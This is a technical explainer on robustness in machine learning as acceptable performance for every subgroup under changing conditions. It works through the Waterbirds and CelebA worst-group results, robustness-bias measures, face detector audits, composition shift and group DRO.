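# Robustness as sustained performance for every subgroup under changing data and conditions

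## What robustness has meant, and the proposal to widen it

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when its inputs or surroundings change. Engineers often test for it by changing an input slightly, such as by adding noise to a photograph or rewording a question, and checking whether the output changes. Some researchers in responsible AI, the effort to build and use AI systems in ways that respect people's rights and well-being, want a broader definition. They would call a system robust only if it keeps performing acceptably for every subgroup of the population it deals with, even when the data or the conditions of use change.

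A model, here, is a program that learns a task from examples. Developers give it, for example, thousands of correctly labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They then run the model on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. Unless otherwise specified, it is an average over the whole test set, so it can be high even when the model fails badly on some part of the data. A subgroup is a part of the data defined by an attribute or combination of attributes, such as women over 65. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the subgroup it handles worst.

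### A good average with a failing subgroup

The usual demonstration is a set of doctored bird photographs called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut the birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model's task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which made the background a good clue to the type of bird, though not a reliable one. Crossing bird type with background gives four groups of very different sizes, which *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists as follows (the percentages follow from the counts):

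| Group | Training images | Share of training images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, in the ordinary way, by minimising the average error. Its accuracy on the test images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group, not much better than guessing between the two possible answers. Training accuracy did not reveal this gap, because the model labelled the training images perfectly in all four groups.

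The average hides this because of how it weights the groups. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training images, so waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of the total. A model that got every waterbird on land wrong and every other image right would score 98.8% by this method. If every test image counted equally instead, waterbirds on land would make up 11% of the total, and the same model would score 88.9%. The score drops only because the mix of images changes. This is a simple case of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on.

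Sagawa and colleagues found the same thing with images of people. They trained a model to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The model's accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group, which is below chance.

These numbers are old, and image models have improved a lot since then. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A^2*, fitted a simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a family of vision models pretrained on large image collections. The largest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, reached 97.8% test accuracy on Waterbirds and 92.8% on the worst group. A version about a fiftieth of that size reached 88.7% and 72.7%. OpenCLIP, which matches images to captions and had no training on this task, reached 73.5% and 46.9%. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*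 (2026) leaves Waterbirds out of its final evaluation because DINOv2 and two other models did not seem to learn the link between background and bird. That is hard to reconcile with the 16-point gap in the small DINOv2 model, though it fits the large one reasonably well. The best models have closed most of the gap, but smaller or less suitable ones still show it, so Waterbirds is now partly a historical example.

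### An unsettled word

Whether a model like the 2019 one counts as robust depends on the definition. In the narrowest sense, a classifier is robust if small changes to its input don't change its output. In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) describe this as the common understanding. The changes are often adversarial, meaning that someone designed them to mislead the model. In the paper's formal version, a classification is robust at a point if all nearby points get the same classification. The classification doesn't have to be correct, so a model that labels every bird "landbird" is perfectly robust in this sense, even though it misclassifies every waterbird.

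Researchers still use the term in this sense, including for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) relies on rephrased prompts to measure robustness. It describes this as a first step, because realistic shifts also include changes in the tools an agent calls and in how people use the agent.

Other definitions refer to performance, and so include correctness. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep predicting reliably under specified changes in its input, whether caused by an attacker, sensor noise, bad weather or the passing of time. NIST, the US standards agency, takes its wording from an international standard. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a robust system is able "to maintain its level of performance under a variety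 of circumstances". This definition covers a broad range of circumstances but doesn't specify for whom performance must be maintained. NIST treats reporting accuracy separately for each segment of the data as optional, and it covers fairness under a separate heading.

The problem is more pressing in the European Union, because its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify how to measure robustness. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, reviewed the competing definitions and called the notion "conceptually ambiguous". In computer vision alone, they found people using the word to mean plain accuracy on a test set, generalisation to new domains, tolerance of corrupted images and resistance to attack. One technical report that the EU has adopted as a standard describes robustness, in their paraphrase, as keeping up performance under any circumstances,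 which no system could literally do. They propose asking of any robustness claim what is supposed to be robust, and to what.

Medicine has the best counts of how people use the word. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, started from 6,920 distinct records and kept the 274 that described a definite notion of robustness. From these they extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, type of data, type of model and robustness concept. They sorted the concepts into eight kinds:

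- disturbed inputs
- missing data
- wrong or uncertain labels
- imbalanced data
- the choice of input features
- the choices made in building the model
- external data and domain shift (new populations, tasks or care settings)
- adversarial attacks

Disturbed inputs were the most common, at 142 of the 526 combinations (27%). Patient subgroups have no heading of their own. Balendran and colleagues list a study that tested sepsis prediction across age groups, genders and races as an example of domain shift, in the same table cell as a change of CT scanner. They say that robustness for minority groups is directly relevant to fairness, but they treat the two as separate, overlapping principles.

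The 27% is probably a high estimate of how much of the field uses "robustness" to mean robustness to disturbance, because the search relied mostly on the terms "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and the last two refer to disturbance. The search also stopped in March 2023, so it misses nearly all the work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

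Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) cover that later period in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. They list seventeen robustness concepts, including "group robustness", the resistance of performance to shifts in subpopulations, which they assess by the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. The list also includes vendor robustness (sustained performance on another manufacturer's scanner), longitudinal robustness (sustained performance over time) and prevalence-shift robustness (sustained performance when a disease becomes more or less common). Under the wider definition these are no longer separate varieties, because a new scanner or a new year is a condition under which the model has to do well for each group.

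Xian and colleagues also looked at what developers test. Of the more than 50 biomedical foundation models they examined, 31.4% came with no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, reported for 33.3% of the models, was consistent performance across several datasets. They consider this a convenient proxy and not a guarantee, because it is generally unknown how the datasets relate to one another. Only 9.8% of the models had been tested on data from an external site. Most developers would have to supply far more evidence than they do now to show results for every subgroup under every condition.

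### Dooley's definition

The subgroup wording comes from Dooley's (2023) doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, *Expanding Robustness in Responsible AI for Novel Bias Mitigation*. The dissertation describes robustness as an emerging aspect of responsible AI, concerned with maintaining a model's performance through uncertainty and variation "for all subgroups of a data population".

This definition reads better as a proposal, although it is worded as a description of what the field already means by robustness. Two sentences later in the same abstract, Dooley gives the common definition, which concerns a system's output under changes to its input data, and says he will broaden it. When he explains the traditional notion at more length in his introduction, he discusses noise, outliers and attacks but not subgroups. The phrase about all subgroups is therefore mostly his own addition,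 and he does not specify which subgroups or variations he means, or how much loss of performance would be too much.

His own studies mostly measure something narrower. Two of the three compare how easily a disturbance changes a model's output for different groups. One uses adversarial perturbations to look for what he and his co-workers call robustness bias, and the other audits face detection systems under common kinds of image noise. These comparisons are useful, but they don't show whether performance is acceptable for everyone. A model can be equally hard to disturb on two subgroups and still be wrong about one of them most of the time. If it is equally fragile on both, the comparison shows no bias even though the model serves everyone poorly.

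The third study deals more directly with performance. Dooley searches over network designs and training settings for face recognition models that combine a low error rate with small differences between groups, and finds designs that beat the existing ones on both counts. He mainly varies the design of the model. He also tests the resulting models on further face datasets, which partly changes the conditions, but he doesn't set a level that each group must reach on each dataset.

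### The proposal in exact form

To turn Dooley's phrase into something that a test could confirm or refute, one has to fix four things: a metric *M*, a list of subgroups *G*, a list of conditions *Q* and a floor *c*. Write *M*(*g*, *q*) for the model's score on subgroup *g* under condition *q*. The system is robust, in the wide sense, if

$$M(g, q) \ge c \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and every } q \in Q.$$

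Five subgroups and four conditions give twenty scores. If any one of them is below the floor, the claim of robustness fails, however high the others are.

The performance-based definitions already contain most of this. The metric corresponds to the question "robustness of what" from Tamponi and colleagues, and the conditions correspond to "robustness to what". A floor is also familiar. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) give the example of an image classifier that must keep a specified minimum accuracy under noise of a stated severity, although they define fairness separately and the example involves no subgroups. The new parts are *G* and the word "every". The formula also differs from a measure of the gap between groups, such as the one Xian and colleagues describe. If the floor is 90%, two subgroups at 55% each fail even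 though there is no gap between them, while subgroups at 92% and 99% pass.

Whether a model counts as robust then depends on how the four parts are filled in. For Waterbirds, the metric can be accuracy, *G* the four groups, and the ordinary test images the only condition. With a floor of 90%, the 2019 model fails, at 60.0%, and the large DINOv2 model passes, at 92.8%. With a floor of 95%, both fail, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either floor.

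Changing the list of conditions can reverse a verdict just as easily. Rammohan and colleagues also tested iFAM, a method that trains a model to focus on the relevant parts of an image, and it reached about 96% on the worst group, enough for the higher floor. When they restricted the test to birds away from the centre of the picture, iFAM's worst-group accuracy dropped by 18.2 points, compared with 10.6 for their own method. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a similar weakness when the four groups stay the same but the mix of species inside the minority group changes moderately. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most of the training methods it compares. A good worst-group score on a single test set therefore shows how a model performs under only one condition.

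The choice of subgroups matters at least as much. The imaginary model described earlier gets every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right. If it is tested on images in the training proportions, splitting the results by type of bird gives 95.0% accuracy on waterbirds and 100% on landbirds, while splitting them by background gives 98.4% on land and 100% on water. All four groups meet a 90% minimum, so an auditor would find the 0% accuracy for waterbirds on land only by splitting the results by bird type and background together.

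Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the choice of metric with two systems in which different errors matter most. A filter that selects safe videos for children needs nearly everything it lets through to be harmless, even if it blocks some acceptable videos. The operator of a system for spotting shoplifters may prefer to catch most of them and accept false alerts. One model can do well by the first standard and badly by the second, for the same subgroup under the same condition.

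The wide definition is therefore closer to a template than to a finished standard. With a low floor, two large subgroups and one familiar condition, almost any working system counts as robust. If *G* contains every possible combination of attributes, some subgroups will have only one or two people, and a single mistake can then disprove the claim that the system is robust.

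## Stability under input disturbance, and how it differs between groups

Researchers probably test slightly altered inputs more often than any other condition that could go on the list *Q*. Many of these tests measure output stability, the degree to which a model gives the same output when its input changes slightly, whether or not that output is correct.

Stability under disturbance is usually defined geometrically. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own answer, and the decision boundary is the surface between them. The distance *d*(*x*) from an input *x* to the nearest part of the boundary is the size of the smallest change that would alter the answer. Testers choose a disturbance budget, τ, the largest change they want the model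 to withstand. The answer for *x* is stable within the budget if *d*(*x*) is greater than τ.

An adversarial disturbance moves the input across the model's decision boundary by a short route. Natural disturbances, such as blur, snow or sensor noise, arise independently of the model and mostly move the input in other directions. A photograph can therefore keep its predicted label under a lot of natural noise, even if a tiny computed change would flip it.

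### Why stability and accuracy come apart

The model that classifies every bird as a landbird is an extreme case. It has no decision boundary, so no disturbance can change its prediction.

A model can be right on every undisturbed input and still fail under a small disturbance. For example, a model might sort parcels into light and heavy with a cut-off at 500 grams, when every parcel weighs either 499 or 501 grams. The model is right every time, but an attacker who can shift each reading by two grams in either direction can make it wrong every time. Even a disturbance that is the same for every parcel can cause errors in only one group. If a faulty scale reads two grams too high, the model is wrong about every light parcel and no heavy one.

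*Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to text, performs well on ordinary images but has no resistance to adversarial changes. Systems that use CLIP to process images inherit this weakness. In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), the multimodal model LLaVA performed best on clean images when it used the original CLIP, but targeted attacks on that version succeeded 100% of the time.

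A simple inequality connects the two properties. Say a model is right about a share *a* of a subgroup on clean inputs, and a disturbance changes its answer for a share *f* of the subgroup. Accuracy can only change where the answer changes, so the accuracy *a*′ on disturbed inputs satisfies

$$a - f \le a' \le a + f.$$

If *a* is 95% and *f* is 3%, the subgroup's performance is still at least 92%. If *a* is 60% and *f* is zero, its performance stays at 60%. Stability limits how far performance can move from its starting point but doesn't determine that starting point, so a tester using this method to show that a subgroup stays above a floor needs both numbers for that subgroup.

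The upper half of the inequality also matters in practice, because a changed answer is sometimes better. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) discusses cases where mild image corruption raises a model's accuracy. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 14 corruptions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

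### Robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, asked whether some groups lie closer to the decision boundary than others. This is the study behind the "robustness bias" part of Dooley's dissertation. For a group *P*, they calculate the share of members that the model classifies correctly and that are farther than τ from the boundary:

$$\hat I_P(\tau) = \frac{\left|\{x \in P : \text{the model is right about } x \text{ and } d(x) > \tau\}\right|}{|P|}.$$

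When τ is zero, this share is the group's accuracy. As τ grows, the share falls, and it falls faster for a group with many members near the boundary. Everyone counted at a given τ stays correctly classified under any disturbance up to that size, while a perfect attacker could make the model misclassify everyone else. The formula therefore gives the group's accuracy under the worst disturbance of size up to τ. It can serve as the score *M*(*g*, *q*) in the wide definition, with accuracy as the metric and "any change up to τ" as the condition.

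Their toy example has two kinds of data point, round ones and crosses, and two classifiers that are both 100% accurate on both kinds. With the first classifier, a disturbance of size τ can flip the predictions for 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses, so in the notation above they score 0.3 and 0.7. With the second, it can flip 30% of each, so both score 0.7. An ordinary accuracy table would show no difference between the two classifiers. But if every group must score at least 0.6, the first classifier fails on the round points and only the second passes.

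Nanda and colleagues don't set a floor, however. They compare groups, using the gap

$$RB(P,\tau) = \left|\Pr(d(x) > \tau \mid x \in P, \text{ right}) - \Pr(d(x) > \tau \mid x \notin P, \text{ right})\right|.$$

This is 0.4 for the first classifier and zero for the second. Both probabilities are calculated only over inputs the model classifies correctly, so the measure can show no bias between groups even when the model's accuracy differs greatly between them.

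Because the gap depends on the budget, they also summarise each group by the area under its whole curve, which I will write as *A*(*P*) only in the formula:

$$\sigma(P) = \frac{A(P) - A(\text{rest})}{A(\text{rest})}.$$

A negative value means that the group is less robust than the rest of the data. The area is the group's average distance to the boundary, with every misclassified member counted as zero. It therefore equals the group's accuracy multiplied by the average distance of its correctly classified members. This brings accuracy back into the measure, but it also lets larger distances offset errors. A group with 100% accuracy and an average distance of 0.2 has the same area as one with 50% accuracy and an average distance of 0.4, so σ would be zero despite a 50-point difference in accuracy. Of the three quantities, only the original curve can show whether each group gets acceptable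 performance.

### Estimating the distance, and what it showed for faces

A short formula gives *d*(*x*) exactly for a linear classifier. The boundary of a deep network is too complex for such a formula, so Nanda and colleagues estimated upper and lower bounds on the distance.

The upper estimate comes from an adversarial attack, which searches for a slightly altered image that gets a different answer from the model. If it finds one at a distance of 0.8, the boundary is at most 0.8 away, and it may be nearer because the attack may have missed a closer image. The lower estimate comes from randomized smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an image and uses how strongly they favor one answer to calculate a radius within which the averaged answer almost certainly won't change. The true distance should lie between the two estimates, but only roughly, because the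 lower one strictly applies to the averaged model and not to the original.

Either estimate may be more accurate for some groups than for others. If an attack searches less effectively on one group's images, that group will look more robust than it is. Nanda and colleagues therefore checked the estimates on simple linear-boundary models, for which they could calculate the exact distances. They split five image collections into 151 groups by class label, gender or race, and tested whether each estimate correctly showed a group to be more or less robust than the rest. Each of two attack methods did so for 125 groups (83%), and smoothing did so for 101 (67%), where guessing would get about half. On five deep networks, the two attacks agreed in 708 of 755 comparisons, but both could be wrong in the same way. Attacks and smoothing agreed in about 73% of comparisons on UTKFace, a collection of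 labelled faces, and only 54% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Given these results, small differences in σ are probably weak evidence, and differences that recur across models and methods are more convincing.

In all the networks trained on UTKFace to sort faces into five age bands, predictions tended to be less robust for people labelled Black and people aged 40 to 60, and were more robust for people labelled Asian and children up to 15. For the 15–25 and over-60 bands, the direction varied from model to model. Nanda and colleagues conclude that robustness bias depends partly on the data and partly on the model. In Adience, another face collection, they found hardly any bias by gender.

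These networks were often wrong even on undisturbed images. Their accuracy was between 66% and 71% on UTKFace and around 50% on Adience, which has eight age bands. Nanda and colleagues also point out that predicting age from a face is a questionable task, and they use it only to demonstrate the measurement.

### An audit of face detectors

Face detection, or locating the faces in an image, is a more consequential test case because face recognition can't start until it succeeds. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley, Wei and colleagues tested three commercial services (from Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three academic models (MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face) on natural disturbances. They took 66,662 images from four collections and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and digital noise, at five severities each. With the originals, each system had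 5,066,312 images to process.

The results by group were as follows:

- **Age:** the oldest group was always more susceptible to noise than the middle-aged group.
- **Gender presentation:** masculine-presenting people were more susceptible in 19 of the 24 combinations of system and image collection, and feminine-presenting people in 4. The remaining combination showed no bias.
- **Skin type:** darker-skinned people were more susceptible in all six systems. Only one of the four collections had labels for skin type.

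Dooley and colleagues were surprised by the gender result because earlier reports on face recognition had mostly found bias against women. They guess that hair may play a part by changing how much of the image a person's head takes up, but they had no data to test this.

The audit measured stability. The collections had no suitable record of where the faces were, so Dooley and colleagues treated each system's output on the clean image as the correct answer and scored its output on the corrupted versions against that. This isolates the effect of the noise, which was their aim, but it also means that a face the system missed in both versions did not count as an error. If the system missed a face in the clean image and then found it in the corrupted one, the correct detection counted as a mistake. Their abstract calls some groups "more susceptible to errors", where an error is a departure from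 the system's output on the clean image. In terms of the inequality above, the audit gives evidence about *f* for each group but not about *a*.

The second complication is lighting. In dimly lit images, the difference between darker- and lighter-skinned people shrank to zero, but all the systems except YOLO5Face were less stable on dim images than on bright ones. The difference most likely disappeared because detection became less stable for lighter-skinned people, which is not an improvement. *Q* would therefore need to list bright and dim light separately, with each group's score under each.

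A gap can also close because conditions improve. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars at three levels of image contrast and measured how often they missed pedestrians. Four detectors missed light- and dark-skinned pedestrians at significantly different rates at the contrast level with the most bias, but none did at the highest contrast. Miss rates for both groups tended to fall as contrast rose. In both studies the skin-type gap disappears under some condition, and readers need each group's scores to tell whether it closed because performance improved.

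The audit is four years old, and some of the technology has changed since. In face matching, which comes after detection, *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) found that sunglasses caused a large drop in accuracy for the older networks FaceNet and ArcFace but a more moderate one for the newer AdaFace and TransFace. Newer evidence still supports the direction of the audit's age and skin-type results. In tests on *FHIBE*, an image collection that its makers restrict to evaluating and reducing bias, models tended to perform better for younger people and people with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task. These tests measured performance and did not repeat the audit's measurement, so they support only its general picture.

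### Unequal robustness in newer work

More recent studies often use true labels, which makes their results easier to connect with the wide definition. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FairSAM*, trained image classifiers on clean pictures and compared each group's accuracy before and after corruption. These are their results for ordinary training:

| Task | Groups split by | Group A, clean | Group A, corrupted | Group B, clean | Group B, corrupted |
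| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blond hair in portraits | Gender | 97.7% | 97.6% | 93.2% | 82.4% |
| Large nose in portraits | Age | 85.7% | 84.6% | 71.7% | 63.1% |
| Fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | Gender | 81.0% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 63.9% |

The X-ray row is the most informative. The two groups are about equal on clean images, with group B slightly ahead, so a fairness check using only those images would detect no problem. After corruption, group B is more than 14 points behind.

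The network in these tests, ResNet-18, is small and old. Dai and colleagues also tried DINOv3, a much more recent vision model, on classifying gender from faces, with the groups split by age. They gave group B the heavier noise, but group A lost more, falling from 84.9% to 65.6% while group B fell from 92.4% to 84.4%. So newer image features don't remove the problem, and the group with the worse images doesn't necessarily lose more.

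Dai and colleagues compare methods by the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy. This measure treats a rise in accuracy the same as a fall, and it can be small even when a large performance gap remains between the groups. On the nose task, their own training method brought the two drops to 4.0 and 5.0 points, but the accuracies on corrupted images were still 81.8% and 69.8%.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, found something similar for attacks on income data. They trained models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. With ordinary training, their logistic regression model predicted a high income for men 18.95 percentage points more often than for women, and an attack widened that gap by another 4.91 points. After adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has already altered, the attack widened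 the gap by only 0.70 points, but the gap on clean data was still 18.48 points.

That gap concerns how often the model predicts a high income, which doesn't directly measure performance. The share of actual high earners whom the model recognises is a closer measure. On clean data, men's advantage on this measure rose from 12.2 points with ordinary training to 17.3 with adversarial training. The figures varied by four or five points across the three runs, so the increase may be due to chance, but they show no sign of improvement.

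Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, give theoretical reasons to expect that training for stability will sometimes hurt small groups. They analysed a simplified model with two features. One always determines the right answer, and the other is spurious, meaning that it usually goes along with the answer but doesn't determine it, like the background in Waterbirds. When the spurious feature was easier to learn and the two features agreed in 95% of the training data, training on disturbed inputs made the classifier rely more on the spurious feature, which harms the groups in which the features disagree. When the genuine feature was easier to learn, the effect was reversed. Training with a limit on how much the disturbance could change each input number also helped across a broad range of settings if the correlation was only moderate.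 All the experiments used synthetic data, so they show that these effects are possible but not how common they are.

Some of this work compares types of object instead of groups of people. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated guaranteed robustness for each class in 22 image models trained to resist attack. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. More robust models also tended to have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes. Scale may explain part of this, since doubling every class's score would also double the gap. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the performance of detectors trained on clear daytime scenes fell most for buses in bad weather, while pedestrian detection usually fell by less than 15% in fog and snow.

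There is plenty of evidence on how stable multimodal models, which take both images and text, are under disturbance, but much less on how their stability differs between groups. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) measured how often answers about medical scans changed under alterations that shouldn't matter. For one type of MRI scan, reversing the order of the images changed 28.4% of GPT-5.4's answers and 13.5% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's, while rewording the question changed about 12% for both. On another type of scan, reversing the image order changed 64.3% of the answers from MedGemma-27B, a model made for medicine. MedGemma's percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so they probably rest on very few cases. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) is far larger, with 11 models and 133 kinds and strengths of disturbance, but it uses two general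 question sets that aren't designed for comparing groups of people.

*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 2,000 faces balanced by race and gender and varied how tightly the images were cropped. On gender classification, the results of models that write their answer one word at a time changed by less than four percentage points between the tight and the loose crop. Diffusion models, which refine the whole answer over several steps, had the opposite gender bias to the word-by-word models. A finding about which gender a disturbance harms may therefore not apply to another family of models.

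Low accuracy can also distort such comparisons. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine open multimodal models whether two photographs showed the same person. Some of the less accurate models looked fair only because their error rates were high for every group. Similarly, the constant classifier does well in a stability test because its output never changes.

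### Instability as a warning sign

The evidence so far mostly shows stability and performance diverging. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) found a case in which one helps to predict the other, using Waterbirds, where training accuracy does not reveal that a model will fail on birds against unusual backgrounds. Kumar proposes that the model classifies most images with a shared rule based on background and memorises the exceptions one by one, which should make its predictions on those exceptions easier to change by disturbing the input.

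Kumar trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, blurred every training image by the same amount, and flagged the images whose predicted label changed. He didn't use background labels. The prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, the two rare groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water, the two common groups.

As a detector of rare cases this is far from perfect. It found 169 of the 240 images in the rare groups, or 70.4%. Because the common groups are so much bigger, they still supplied 293 of the 462 flagged images, which means that only 36.6% of the flags were right. Kumar then split each type of bird into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the model, drawing equally often from each of the four resulting sets. For comparison, he also trained a model that drew equally from the four true groups:

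| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Balanced with blur flags | Balanced with true groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

The worst group's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four-fifths of the improvement that the true group labels gave. Nearly all the benefit went to waterbirds on land. The flag counts may explain this. About half the flagged waterbirds were on land, so the new sampling raised that group from 1.2% of the training images to around 13%. Only a third of the flagged landbirds were on water, and the share of landbirds on water rose from 3.8% to about 9%.

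Measuring stability exposed a weakness that training accuracy had hidden, when nobody had labelled the groups. The improvement came from changing the mix of training images, and Kumar doesn't report whether the retrained model's answers were more stable than before. The result therefore supports measuring stability as an easy way to find subgroups that need attention, but gives much less reason to use it in place of measuring how well the model does on them.

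It is also a single run on a single dataset, and the choice of blur may matter a lot. Kumar tested only one disturbance, a blur at a single strength that wiped out fine detail but left broad shapes and colours. In Waterbirds, that probably removes more of the bird than of the background, so predictions are most likely to flip on images where the two don't match. A disturbance that scrambled the background and left the bird sharp might flag quite different images.

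## Kinds of distribution shift, and training against them

Kumar's retraining helped the worst group by changing how often the model was trained on each kind of image, without changing the images themselves. The data a model receives in use can change in the same way. For example, a hospital may start treating more patients over 65 who are much like the over-65s it treated before. This is a composition shift, in which only the proportions of the subgroups change. If the hospital instead buys a new scanner, the images of every subgroup change even if the mix of patients doesn't. This is a within-group shift. The distinction matters for the wide definition because a developer can use existing data to check a model against every possible composition shift, but not against within-group shifts.

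### Changes in the mix and changes inside a group

Write $P_g$ for the distribution of inputs and right answers in subgroup *g*, and $\alpha_g$ for that subgroup's share of the data. The data as a whole then has the distribution

$$P = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g.$$

A composition shift replaces the shares $\alpha_g$ with new shares $\beta_g$ and leaves every $P_g$ alone. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) states this as a formal assumption: in each group, inputs and outcomes have the same joint distribution in training and in use, and only the groups' shares may differ. A within-group shift changes at least one $P_g$, and it can do so in several ways:

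- The inputs change, but any given input still has the same right answer. Darker lighting changes photographs of birds without changing which birds they show.
- The outcome rates change. In winter, pneumonia may become more common among patients over 65, although the X-rays of those who have it look the same as before.
- The relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so that the same input now has a different right answer. After a few years of inflation, for example, the same job and education may go with an income above $50,000 when they previously didn't.

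Real shifts often combine these kinds. *TPO* (2026) describes one such case in preference training, where developers adjust a language model using people's choices between answers. The groups' shares may change, each group may start writing different prompts, and a group's preferences about the same answers may vary because the feedback is noisy or people disagree.

Whether a change counts as a composition shift also depends on how the tester defines the groups. A rise in pneumonia among women over 65 is a within-group shift if the groups are based on age and sex, but a composition shift if each group is also split into patients with and without pneumonia. The four Waterbirds groups are split in this way, since each combines a correct answer with a background. Finer groups can therefore turn some within-group shifts into composition shifts, but they can't do this for a new scanner unless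 the data already include images from it.

### Why the worst mix is the worst single group

Suppose the groups stay fixed and the model is right about a share $a_g$ of group *g*. On a population with shares $\beta_g$, its average accuracy is

$$A(\beta) = \sum_g \beta_g a_g, \qquad \beta_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g \beta_g = 1.$$

Let $a_{\min}$ be the accuracy of the worst group. Every $a_g$ is at least $a_{\min}$, so

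$$A(\beta) \ge \sum_g \beta_g a_{\min} = a_{\min}.$$

A population made up entirely of the worst group has an average accuracy of $a_{\min}$, so the lowest average over all possible mixes is the accuracy of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues use the same argument for the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the right one.

If a model is 95% accurate on a group that makes up 90% of the data and 80% accurate on a second group that makes up the other 10%, its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5%. If the mix becomes 50/50, the average drops to 87.5%, although the model's accuracy on each group has not changed. In the worst mix, all the data comes from the second group and the average is 80%.

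A simple bound limits how far the average can move. Measure the shift in proportions by $\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |\beta_g - \alpha_g|$, which is the share of the data that moves from one group to another. Each unit that moves can change the average by at most the difference between the best and worst groups, so

$$|A(\beta) - A(\alpha)| \le \delta\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min}).$$

The same bound holds for a model's risk, meaning its average loss, with the range of group risks in place of the range of accuracies. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. In the example, moving to a 50/50 mix is a shift of 0.4, and the range of group risks is 0.15. The bound is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, or 6 points, which equals the drop from 93.5% to 87.5%. With two groups the bound is always exact. With more groups it can be larger than the actual change, because some of the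 data may move between groups that the model handles equally well.

In the notation of the wide definition, a composition shift doesn't change any of the scores *M*(*g*, *q*), so testing a model on ten populations that differ only in their mix of groups tests only one condition. If the worst group scores 80% today, the average will be at least 80% for every future mix of the same groups, setting aside the error in estimating each group's accuracy. Worst-group accuracy on today's data gives no such guarantee for other kinds of shift, such as a new scanner, which could push any group's accuracy below 80%.

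The argument also assumes that the model doesn't change, but training on a different mix produces a different model, with different group accuracies. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, show this in a simulation. They varied the training mix for TabPFN, a general-purpose model for data in tables, and kept the test groups equal in size. When the two larger groups together made up 90% of the training data, average accuracy across the groups was about 66%, and accuracy on the worst group was about 31%.

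### Group DRO, step by step

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which gives a large group much more influence than a small one. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

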